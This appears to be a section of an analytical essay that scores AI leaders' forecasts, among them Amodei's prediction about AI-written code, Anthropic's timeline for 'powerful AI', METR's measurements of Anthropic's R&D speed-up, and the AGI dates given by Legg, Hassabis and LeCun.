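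In October, Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share sale that Claude had written more than 90 percent of code contributions in September. Montoro (2026) pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the company did not define a contribution, which could be a line, a modification or a whole set of changes. Anthropic probably meant merged code, because in an amended version it also described code contributed to its codebase (Europa Press, *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic*, 2026). A prospectus is better evidence than a remark in an interview, since investors can sue over false statements in it.

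Google was still somewhat short of 90 percent in April 2026. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* gives the company's own count of the share of new code generated by AI, which was 25 percent in October 2024, 50 percent in autumn 2025 and 75 percent in April 2026. Google's engineers review that code before accepting it.

Nobody measures AI's share of code for the whole industry, but two figures from autumn 2026 give a rough idea. A survey by JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put AI's share of new code at 47 percent (Cross, 2026, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*). On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, AI agents started more than 40 percent of pull requests (proposals to change shared code) in September, up from 17 percent in March (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*).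 A pull request can contain one line or thousands. People also use AI for many of the pull requests they start themselves, so AI's share of the lines could be well above 40 percent.

A year after the forecast, *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on the technology blog Daring Fireball, concluded that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of all lines of code written that day, though its author had expected to mock Amodei. The post gave no data, and it counted all generated code, including programs that nobody would otherwise have written.

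### A verdict for each reading

| Reading | AI's share in autumn 2025 | When it reached 90 percent | Verdict | Delay after September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All merged code in the world | Perhaps 20 to 25 percent | Probably not yet | Miss | Nearly 15 months so far |
| Every line generated in the world | Perhaps 40 percent | Unknown, possibly by March 2026 | Probably a miss | At least several months |
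| Anthropic's merged code | About 50 percent | Between May and September 2026 | Miss | 8 to 12 months |
| Every useful line at Anthropic | Closer to 90 than to 50 percent | Unknown, possibly in late 2025 | Undecidable | Probably a few months at most |

AI Forecast Ledger was therefore right to count the forecast as a miss. The forecast was wrong on its most natural reading, and also on the narrower reading that is easiest to check, which covers only Anthropic's merged code. Amodei can defend it only by counting code that programmers normally leave out when they say how much they have written.

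In October 2025, Greenblatt expected Anthropic to reach 90 percent between December 2025 and June 2026, 9 to 15 months after the original forecast. Anthropic took 14 to 18 months, so he was about right or slightly too optimistic himself.

The claim about "essentially all" code cannot be judged right or wrong because it says "may". Without that word, it would have been wrong even for Anthropic, where Claude's share of merged lines was still somewhat above 80 percent two months after the deadline.

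### What the miss costs in bits

Amodei gave no probability, but Greenblatt inferred one from the wording. Someone who says "three to six months" probably thinks the event is as likely to happen before about four and a half months as after, which might put the chance of success within six months at 65 percent. Suppose a sceptic gave it 20 percent. Amodei then gave the actual outcome, a miss, 35 percent and the sceptic gave it 80, so the sceptic gains

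log₂(0.80 / 0.35) ≈ 1.2 bits

This makes the result about 2.3 times as likely under the sceptic's forecast as under Amodei's. Greenblatt thought he would have won a little over one bit. Even a sceptic who was certain Amodei would be wrong would have gained only 1.5 bits, because Amodei, on this interpretation, gave himself a 35 percent chance of being wrong. If Amodei's "I think" meant 90 percent confidence, the sceptic who gave his forecast a 20 percent chance would gain three bits.

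A single deadline favours people who expected the change to take much longer, since it ignores how late the event came. One can instead score the probability each person gave to the period in which it happened. These figures are invented:

| Period after the forecast | Amodei | Slow sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| First 6 months | 65% | 20% |
| Next 12 months | 30% | 10% |
| Later or never | 5% | 70% |

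Amodei would beat the slow sceptic by 1.6 bits if his forecast was about Anthropic's merged code. That code reached 90 percent in the second period, after his deadline, but he had given that period three times as much probability as the sceptic had. If the forecast was about all merged code in the world, the third row applies and the sceptic would win by 3.8 bits.

### Why share of code says little about productivity

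AI can write a high share of code without taking over much of the work people used to do. If an engineer who writes 100 lines a day by hand gets an AI that adds another 700, output rises eightfold and AI's share is 87.5 percent, but the engineer still writes as much as before. Anthropic's figures for the second quarter of 2026 are similar, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and Claude writing more than 80 percent of it. Its engineers probably do write much less by hand now, though we can't infer that from the share alone. One reported having written no code for about five months.

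The extra code also varies in value. Greenblatt argued that AI makes low-value code easy to produce, so people generate a lot of it. In a staff survey, Anthropic found that 27 percent of the work its employees did with Claude was work they would not otherwise have done. Some of that work is valuable. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the job would have taken a person four years.

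Writing code is also only part of an engineer's job. If it takes up a fraction *p* of the working week and AI makes it *s* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

This is Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If writing code takes 40 percent of an engineer's week and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes about 1.6 times faster. Even if writing code took no time, the job would go only about 1.7 times faster, because the engineer still has to decide what to build, check the code and talk to colleagues.

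In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, comparing early adopters with companies that had not yet adopted them. The tools made coding more productive, but output did not rise by as much. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the proposed changes needed revision. Anthropic also reported a bottleneck in its own code reviews.

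Estimates of the overall productivity gain are therefore much smaller than the growth in code. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20 percent, up from about 5 percent six months earlier. If he was right, the speed-up was still small around the time he called the 90 percent forecast "absolutely true". Anthropic's research staff gave a much higher estimate in March 2026. The median respondent, out of 130, estimated producing four times as much with the company's best model as without AI. But respondents were judging their own output, and Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower.

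The amount of code has since become an even poorer guide to productivity. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed on average more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, up from eight times in the previous quarter. Productivity can hardly have risen more than fivefold in one quarter, and the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. In August, Claude did only 26 percent of the work of developing new models, according to ABC Color's *Claude ya realiza el 26 % del trabajo para crear nuevos modelos* (2026).

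### Why programmers' jobs did not shrink in step

Many people took the forecast to be about jobs. Fore wrote that it could "kill thousands of jobs in software development", and Amodei later complained that people thought it had been wrong "because we didn't fire 90% of the engineers". He had told Froman that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do, make the main design decisions and judge whether the result was secure. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as they still had such work to do.

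That part of the forecast has held up well so far. In *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it. Chen and Stratton found that the gains in coding productivity did not fully carry over into changes in employment either. Cheaper code can also increase demand for software, and Krishna expected the most productive companies to win customers and build more products.

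Amodei told Patel that several steps separate AI writing 90 percent of the lines of code from companies needing 90 percent fewer engineers. AI would first have to write all the code, then do 90 percent of an engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing and writing memos, and then do all of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers could move on to managing AI and other higher-level work. He expects demand for software engineers to fall by 90 percent eventually, but he gave Patel no date.

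## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

Amodei gave dates for human-level AI well before his forecast about code. In August 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him when to expect something "kind of human level" in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. Amodei said it depended on the threshold, but that a model that still seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" after an hour's conversation could arrive "in two or three years", or between August 2025 and August 2026.

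This was a fairly low threshold. Amodei said that a model at that level might not be able to take over most AI research or seriously change how the economy works. He also said only that this "could" happen, unless companies or governments slowed development for safety reasons. Later in the interview he gave odds of perhaps "50-50" for his warning that models might help people make biological weapons within two or three years, and he may have meant similar odds by "could".

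Read literally, the forecast had come true by August 2026, and possibly a year earlier. By the end of 2025, the best models could discuss almost any subject in an ordinary conversation as an educated person would. Patel suggested a harder standard, a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell the machine from a person. A suspicious judge with an hour might still catch a model inventing facts, but Amodei had not said that it would fool a judge. He also correctly predicted that models at this level could not take over AI research. If "could" meant a 50 percent probability, his Brier score is 0.25.

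### From "could" to "we expect"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei described a far more capable system, which he called powerful AI. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work independently on tasks that could take weeks, and run in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

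Anthropic has given several versions of the date. Greenblatt collected them in November 2025 in an essay for Redwood Research:

| Date | Source | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Amodei's essay | "could come as early as 2026", but might take much longer |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's submission to the White House science office | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| March 2025 | Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "we expect" it in "late 2026 or early 2027" |
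| September 2025 | Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder | Something like this was still Anthropic's view |

The blog post made the strongest claim and attributed it to Amodei's essay, which had said only that powerful AI might come that early. The submission also stated that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied about an 80 percent chance of powerful AI by then, but someone could believe that and still think the chance by early 2027 was only 25 percent. For his analysis, he assumed Anthropic meant about a 50 percent chance by early 2027.

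Clark has since given lower odds, according to *Anthropic's Jack Clark*, a machine-written gentic.news summary and a weak source. It reports that he put the chance of fully automated AI research at about 30 percent by the end of 2027 and at least 60 percent by the end of 2028. If powerful AI must be able to automate AI research, as Greenblatt argued, Clark's probability for powerful AI by early 2027 should be below 30 percent, which would be a substantial retreat from "we expect".

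Anthropic's securities filings address a related but lower threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes the company's prospectus, which warns that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The threshold is twice the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to research, and an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. This statement makes the 2025 forecast of powerful AI more plausible but doesn't repeat it, because a company can double its pace and still be years from building such AI.

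### Greenblatt's test

To make the forecast checkable, Greenblatt asked what work powerful AI would be able to automate. From Amodei's description he derived three kinds:

- AI research and development, with progress at least as fast as people would achieve
- the remote part of scientific research at most companies and laboratories in most relevant fields
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely

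AI would not have to do all this work at once, because there might not be enough chips. But Greenblatt thought there would be enough chips to automate a substantial share of America's remote white-collar work, perhaps more than a quarter.

He would call the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously could not do any of the three. This deadline is generous because it counts the whole first half of the year as "early 2027". However, the test does not cover cases where AI can do only some of the three. If AI could fully automate AI research but not most office jobs, Anthropic would have been right about the hardest part and wrong about the rest.

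AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people inside the companies, because the companies will try to automate their own work first. Outsiders may have to wait if a company doesn't release its best model.

Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6 percent, mainly because it would require much faster progress than the trends of 2025. By METR's measure, AI was on course to complete tasks that take people 16 hours with a 50 percent success rate by the end of 2026, but only three-hour tasks with an 80 percent success rate. Automating all of engineering would require AI to beat the best engineers at their hardest tasks, and the last few missing skills might take a long time to add. He thought powerful AI might still be one to four years away after engineering was automated.

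He also considered reasons why the trends might be misleading. A major breakthrough could speed everything up, but he estimated that such breakthroughs came about once a decade. He was more sympathetic to the argument that the trend was too short to trust, since AI had barely been able to do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier. That doubt proved justified, because progress in 2026 was faster than he expected.

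### Four checkpoints for 2026

Greenblatt knew of no intermediate predictions from Anthropic apart from the forecast about code, so he worked out what they would be if powerful AI arrived in March 2027. He started from *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress. He estimated that AI in October 2025 had reached the stage the scenario described for June 2025, 27 months before its date for powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast left 17 months, so he compressed the scenario to about 60 percent of its length.

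The checkpoints are Greenblatt's reconstruction, and Anthropic never agreed to them. "Engineers sped up three times" means that AI helps the company as much as if its research engineers did everything, including meetings, three times as fast.

| Checkpoint | Speed-up of engineers | Tasks that AI usually completes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day | Task length close; speed-up probably lower |
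| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks | Probably missed |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Many months | Task length missed; speed-up disputed |
| December 2026 | Research engineering fully automated | Practically all | Almost certainly missed |

In March, METR's leading estimate was a time horizon of about 12 hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Greenblatt assumed that a model's horizon on real engineering tasks inside an AI company was half as long, which gives about six hours, not far short of a working day. The statistical range was very wide.

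The speed-up is harder to establish. Amodei's estimate of 15 to 20 percent early in the year was far below the checkpoint, but Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. Anthropic reported in one document that heavy users' median estimate of their own speed-up was 2 times, slightly above the checkpoint, but wunan, a commenter on LessWrong, did not believe the figure. METR (2026) also gave little weight to an Anthropic staff survey from February, criticising its small sample and the framing of its questions and noting that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

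The June checkpoint was a two-week task, or about 80 working hours, which by Greenblatt's conversion required a METR horizon of about 160 hours. Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April, but METR's tasks were by then too easy to measure its horizon reliably. In November, Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks and estimated the horizon of recent models at about 40 hours, a quarter of what the timeline required in June.

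In October, OpenAI's agents still could not complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. This also suggests that the timeline was too fast, though OpenAI's tasks and models differ from Anthropic's.

Employees' estimates were again ahead of the checkpoint. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* said it was unclear what the staff meant by their estimate of a fourfold productivity gain. Greenblatt wrote there that he would radically shorten his timelines if the estimate were true in the ordinary sense, with each employee doing four hours of work in one.

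AI was well ahead of the timeline on large software tasks that are easy to check. Even if Anthropic was right, Greenblatt had expected models to build huge but easily checked programs, such as a new version of a compiler, only in October or November 2026. By April he had seen them do comparable work. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated a time horizon of between one month and several years for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas.

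Greenblatt had tried two such projects and found that AI completed what looked like three to twelve months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. These tasks suit AI because it can write its own tests and keep revising the program until it passes them, so a bad decision rarely ruins the result. The same setup achieved only a few days' to slightly more than a week's progress on a hard AI research task that depended on choosing good ideas. He had expected the time horizon on easily checked tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, and now thought it was about 20 times as long.

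**December.** Nothing published so far suggests that AI has fully automated research engineering. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Given that growth, the share could be much higher by now, but it would have had to rise extraordinarily fast to approach 100 percent. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extrapolates Anthropic's automation figures and projects an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in late 2027, most of a year after the date in Greenblatt's timeline.

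### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best outside evidence on the September checkpoint. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

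The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that estimates from other ways of analysing the benchmarks range from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. One possible reason is that the index understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the recent growth look faster than it was.

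Readers also cannot check part of the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, including METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

Anthropic's public estimate of how much AI had sped up its research was more cautious than that of METR, its outside evaluator. In August, Anthropic reported that AI made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

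### Did engineers get five times faster?

If overall progress doubles in speed, the researchers' own work may have sped up by much more. Anthropic improves its models partly by using more computing power to train them and partly by developing better methods. Cotra estimates that if better methods explain the whole acceleration, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases, then a two- to threefold acceleration requires four to nine times as much labour, the square of the acceleration. Cotra raised this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster. Anthropic's staff have informally put the figure at about 12.

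Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that when a company's researchers suddenly get more done, it has good reason to buy them more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but Tadepalli's objection is about compute used for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

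The size of the difference is easy to see in a model by Greenblatt that Tadepalli uses:

rate of software progress ∝ labour<sup>0.55</sup> × research compute<sup>0.45</sup>

If research compute stayed on its old path, making software progress 2.5 times as fast would require effective labour to rise by a factor of 2.5<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 5.3, which would just meet the September checkpoint. If research compute rose in the same proportion as labour, each would need to rise only by a factor of 2.5, which would not meet even the June checkpoint. The comparison is rough because the model counts all research labour, while the checkpoints count only engineering.

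It is therefore unclear whether Anthropic's engineers were five times faster in September. The other half of the checkpoint was that AI would complete most engineering tasks that take a person many months and 90 percent of those that take a few weeks. METR's later measurements are far below that, except perhaps for easily checked software.

### Too slow as well as too fast

Greenblatt's own forecast for 2026 was too slow. He had expected December to look roughly like the March checkpoint, with AI usually completing tasks of about a day and speeding engineers up about 1.75 times. A METR horizon of 40 hours is two and a half times the 16 hours the old trend predicted. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had also expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, compared with METR's estimate of about 2 times from all causes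 combined.

For a later milestone, the full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, he gave a probability of about 25 percent at the start of 2025, as he recalled in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). His estimate had fallen to around 15 percent by early 2026. In April 2026 he raised it to just under 30 percent because several models in a row had beaten his expectations and because of the results on easily checked software.

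That does not update his 6 percent estimate, which was for powerful AI by early 2027. In 2025 he said he would raise that estimate to perhaps 15 percent if engineers were about three times faster in June and AI usually completed multi-week tasks. Progress by June was faster than he had expected but probably fell short of those conditions, so by his own rule the estimate should then have been between 6 and 15 percent. METR's assessment in November could justify a higher number.

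Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts sharply after the assessment. One of their models gives a median date of February 2027 for an AI that can replace a company's human researchers, when they keep only the simulations that match METR's result. Their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks such a system is slightly less likely than not to arrive in 2027 and worries that some people are overreacting.

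### The properties of powerful AI, one by one

Current models have some of the properties that Amodei and Anthropic listed:

| Property | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Proves unsolved mathematical theorems | Met | Models have settled major open problems |
| Writes difficult codebases from scratch | Partly met | Months of work on easily checked programs, but often poor code |
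| Writes extremely good novels | Unmet | No AI novel is widely regarded as equal to the best human ones |
| Matches or exceeds Nobel winners in most fields | Partly met | Strong case in mathematics, much weaker in biology and engineering |
| Uses a computer for any remote work better than the most capable people | Partly met | Models can use the tools, but the best one matches professionals on only about 41 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index |
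| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Partly met | About half of week-long, well-specified software tasks |
| Runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Partly met | Usually several times faster than a person on METR's tasks; the possible number of copies is hard to check from outside |

The ability to write a novel may not matter for Anthropic's March 2025 forecast. Amodei's essay included writing among the fields in which powerful AI would surpass a Nobel Prize winner, but the forecast gave only biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering as examples. Anthropic also lowered the standard slightly, from "smarter than" a prizewinner to "matching or exceeding" one.

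The requirement to work for weeks is ambiguous too. Greenblatt could not tell whether Amodei meant tasks that would take a person weeks or tasks that would keep an AI running for weeks. The second reading is much more demanding, because an AI that works ten times as fast as a person could finish 30 weeks of human work in three.

Powerful AI must also have all of these properties at once. The same model that proves a theorem must be able to run a biology project and do an office job equally well, and the evidence that models can do the last two is much weaker. Amodei noted in the 2023 interview that AI was not reaching the human range on every task at the same time, and this is still the main reason current models do not fit the description.

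### What the forecast is worth in bits

The forecast is open until July 2027 under Greenblatt's test. If Anthropic meant 50 percent and it fails, Greenblatt will have given the actual outcome 94 percent and Anthropic 50, so he gains

log₂(0.94 / 0.50) ≈ 0.9 bits

If it succeeds, Anthropic will have given the outcome 50 percent and Greenblatt only 6, so Anthropic gains

log₂(0.50 / 0.06) ≈ 3.1 bits

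A success would be about eight times as likely under Anthropic's probability as under Greenblatt's, while a failure would be less than twice as likely under Greenblatt's as under Anthropic's. Anthropic can therefore expect to do better than Greenblatt if the true chance is above 23 percent, even if it is below 50 percent and the forecast will probably fail.

The stakes depend heavily on what Anthropic meant by its different wordings:

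| Probability that Anthropic meant | Greenblatt's gain if the forecast fails | Anthropic's gain if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 25% ("could") | 0.3 bits | 2.1 bits |
| 50% (Greenblatt's assumption) | 0.9 bits | 3.1 bits |
| 80% (a strong reading of "we expect") | 2.2 bits | 3.7 bits |

These scores shouldn't simply be added to those for the forecast about code, because both forecasts depended on how quickly AI would learn to do software engineering.

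As with Altman's forecasts, a failure after a deliberate slowdown would be weaker evidence that Anthropic had misjudged the technology. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei urged the AI world in a September essay to "slow the pace" at which it improves models. METR found that Anthropic was moving about twice as fast as before in the same period, so his call had not visibly slowed the company by October.

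## Developers who gave later dates

Some developers have given later dates for AGI than Musk, Altman or Amodei, or have kept to the same date for much longer. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind and is now Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028 since about 2000. His co-founder Demis Hassabis gave a date of about 2030 for several years and has recently moved it earlier. Yann LeCun and Andrej Karpathy think current methods lack something important, and their forecasts imply the mid-2030s.

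### Legg's forecast of 2028

At the end of 2009, the year before DeepMind was founded, Legg (2009) wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* that for ten years he had predicted "roughly human level AGI" in 2025. His most likely year (the mode) was still 2025, his mean was 2028, and he was 90 percent sure that the date would fall between 2018 and 2036. He later described the distribution as log-normal and repeated the mode and mean at the end of 2011.

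A log-normal curve rises quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, with a long tail of late dates. It suits a project that can't finish much earlier than expected but could finish much later. The tail pulls the mean past the mode, and the median, the date with even odds on either side, lies between them. Legg's post gave no median, but for a log-normal curve the other two figures determine it:

median = (mean² × mode)<sup>1/3</sup>

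Legg's 2009 probability curve for the arrival of AGI has a mean of 18 years and a mode of 15, counting from the start of 2010. The median is therefore about 17 years, or the beginning of 2027, so Legg gave AGI roughly an even chance of arriving by now.

In October 2023 Shane Legg told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2028. He expected someone to tell him in 2029 that he had been wrong, and stressed that it was "just a 50% chance". He gave the same odds in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

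A forecaster whose opinion stayed the same would gradually move the date later, because each year without AGI rules out part of the original curve. Legg's 2009 curve gave about a 60 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2028. Given that AGI had not arrived by October 2023, the chance on the same curve was just under 50 percent, almost exactly what Legg told Patel. By December 2025 it had fallen to about a third. Legg said 50 percent again that month, which was more optimistic than his old curve unless he had adopted an easier definition of AGI.

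### What the forecast rested on

Legg told Patel that he had formed his view after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which persuaded him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. He reasoned that anyone who found algorithms that could use this growth would benefit. He also expected that in the 2020s developers would be able to train models on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. His predictions about data have held up very well.

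His forecast of computing speed was slightly too fast. In 2009 he predicted that the fastest supercomputer would perform about 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second by 2020. The record holder that year, Japan's Fugaku, reached a little under half of that, and the American machine Frontier passed the mark in 2022. He also expected 10<sup>20</sup> before 2030. That looks out of reach on the test used to rank supercomputers, since the fastest machine at the end of 2025 managed about 1.8 × 10<sup>18</sup>. However, AI needs much less precise arithmetic than that test requires, and a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which xAI had in 2024, can do about 10<sup>20</sup> of these simpler calculations per second.

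The weakest part of the argument was the step from computers to algorithms. Legg admitted that finding the right algorithms was the main question. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the brain's cortex within ten years. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, objected in the comments that other people with similar knowledge would not be 90 percent sure of such a narrow range. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and AGI had similar estimates, but conceded that they were probably a biased sample. In a 2011 interview he said he was 90 percent confident that AGI would arrive by 2050, about 14 years later than his curve implied.

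Legg made one nearer forecast that we can check. At the end of 2011 he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. By the end of 2019 learned versions of each ability existed, but nobody had combined them. DeepMind published the closest match, Gato, in May 2022, about two and a half years late. Gato was a single model that could chat, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm, but it didn't process sound.

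### Minimal and full AGI

Legg now separates two thresholds, The Decoder reports. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have done, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Legg's 50 percent forecast for 2028 is only for minimal AGI, and he expects full AGI three to six years after that. If AGI means full AGI, his date is between 2031 and 2034, which is later than most other company leaders' forecasts.

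Legg has also proposed a way to decide whether a system is minimal AGI. The system would first have to pass a broad set of tests of ordinary cognitive tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings would then search for months for any such task it fails. If they found none, it would count as minimal AGI. This is much better than leaving the decision to the company's chief executive, though someone would still have to choose the teams and decide how often a system may fail. Legg also helped write DeepMind's levels of AGI, a more detailed scale for grading systems.

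### Hassabis's dates, 2023 to 2026

DeepMind's founders pitched the company to investors in 2010 with a two-step plan to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. Hassabis said in 2024 that they had thought of it from the beginning as a twenty-year project, which would end in 2030. McDowell (2026) reports that he told an audience at Stanford in June that the broad course of the plan had gone "unbelievably well".

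Most of his later statements fit that date:

| Statement | Forecast | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade" | By 2033, possibly much earlier |
| January 2025 | "probably a handful of years" | 2028 to 2032 |
| March 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| July 2025 | 50 percent within five years | Even odds by 2030 |
| April 2026 | Very likely within five years | By 2031 |
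| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take one | 2029 to 2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The first forecast comes from Fox Business' *Google DeepMind CEO says human-level AI will be here*, and the three from 2026 come from *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”* (2026), a news report by the Chinese outlet The Paper. The March 2025 forecast was a remark to CNBC, and the July 2025 forecast was made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Fortune (2025) quoted a June 2025 remark that people would begin to "colonize the galaxy" in 2030, but this is about what might follow AGI and shouldn't count as a date for AGI.

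Hassabis's date barely changed until early 2026. His ranges differed before then, but probably more because he was answering different questions than because he had changed his mind, since he gave both "a handful" and "five to ten" within three months. The middle of his range then moved more than a year earlier in four months, from mid-2030 in June to spring 2029 in October. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), Kanchwala reports that he told The Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala adds that other outlets reported longer ranges from him in January and February, so exactly how his forecast changed is disputed.

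Google DeepMind as a company has also become bolder in its forecasts. When it opened an institute in September to study the consequences of AGI, it said that AGI was close (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

Hassabis's new date is more striking because his standard for AGI is high. He requires all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, and has suggested testing whether a system that knows only the physics of 1911 can arrive at general relativity. This standard is much closer to Legg's full AGI than to his minimal version. Legg's figures put full AGI in 2031 at the earliest, so the two founders of the same company now disagree by several years.

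### Fixed and sliding dates

Setting the year that each forecast implied against the year in which it was made shows how differently the dates have behaved:

| Forecast made | Legg | Hassabis | Musk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2027 | | |
| 2023 | 2028 | By 2033 | 2028 to 2029 |
| 2024 | | | 2025 |
| 2025 | 2028 | 2030 | 2025 |
| January 2026 | | 2030 | 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | | 2029 | 2027 |

The figures for Legg are medians, while those for Musk are his nearer dates. If a forecaster always says "in five years", the predicted date moves one year later each year. Musk's predicted date has moved later by about 0.8 years per year since 2024. Legg's has moved later by about 0.1 years per year since 2009, while Hassabis's stayed the same until early 2026 and has since moved earlier.

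A flat line shows that a forecaster hasn't had to keep explaining away failures, but Legg and Hassabis avoided this partly because they chose distant dates. Musk's dates came due after a year or two, so he had to replace them or stop forecasting. Legg hasn't faced that choice yet, but if he says in 2029 that there is a 50 percent chance by 2032, his line will start to rise too.

### LeCun on what language models can never do

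LeCun won a Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks. In 2024 he forecast that human-level AI would arrive in about a decade. He has also made stronger claims about language models, some of which we can already check.

On Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, Yann LeCun described putting an object on a table and then pushing the table. People know that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, so a model trained only on text would never learn it. He said this would be true even of a "GPT-5000". The forecast was clearly wrong, as users were getting the right answer from OpenAI's text models within about a year.

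He argued more broadly that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and a correct answer about one table does not refute that. But he chose the example because it seemed very unlikely to be proved wrong. He had assumed that a model could learn only facts that somebody had written down, when it could also infer unwritten facts from millions of descriptions of things being moved.

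In a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason why language models were "doomed". A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

(1 − *e*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With an error rate of 0.1 percent per token, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37 percent of the time, and a 10,000-token one almost never. The formula is right if mistakes are permanent, but a model that can notice and correct its mistakes has a much lower effective error rate. If it corrects 99 of every 100, the 10,000-token answer is correct about 90 percent of the time. Models began doing this on a large scale in late 2024, when developers trained them to reason at length before answering. OpenAI's proof about matrix multiplication is 111 pages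 long. Long tasks are harder than short ones, as LeCun said, but the problem could be fixed without the major redesign he thought necessary.

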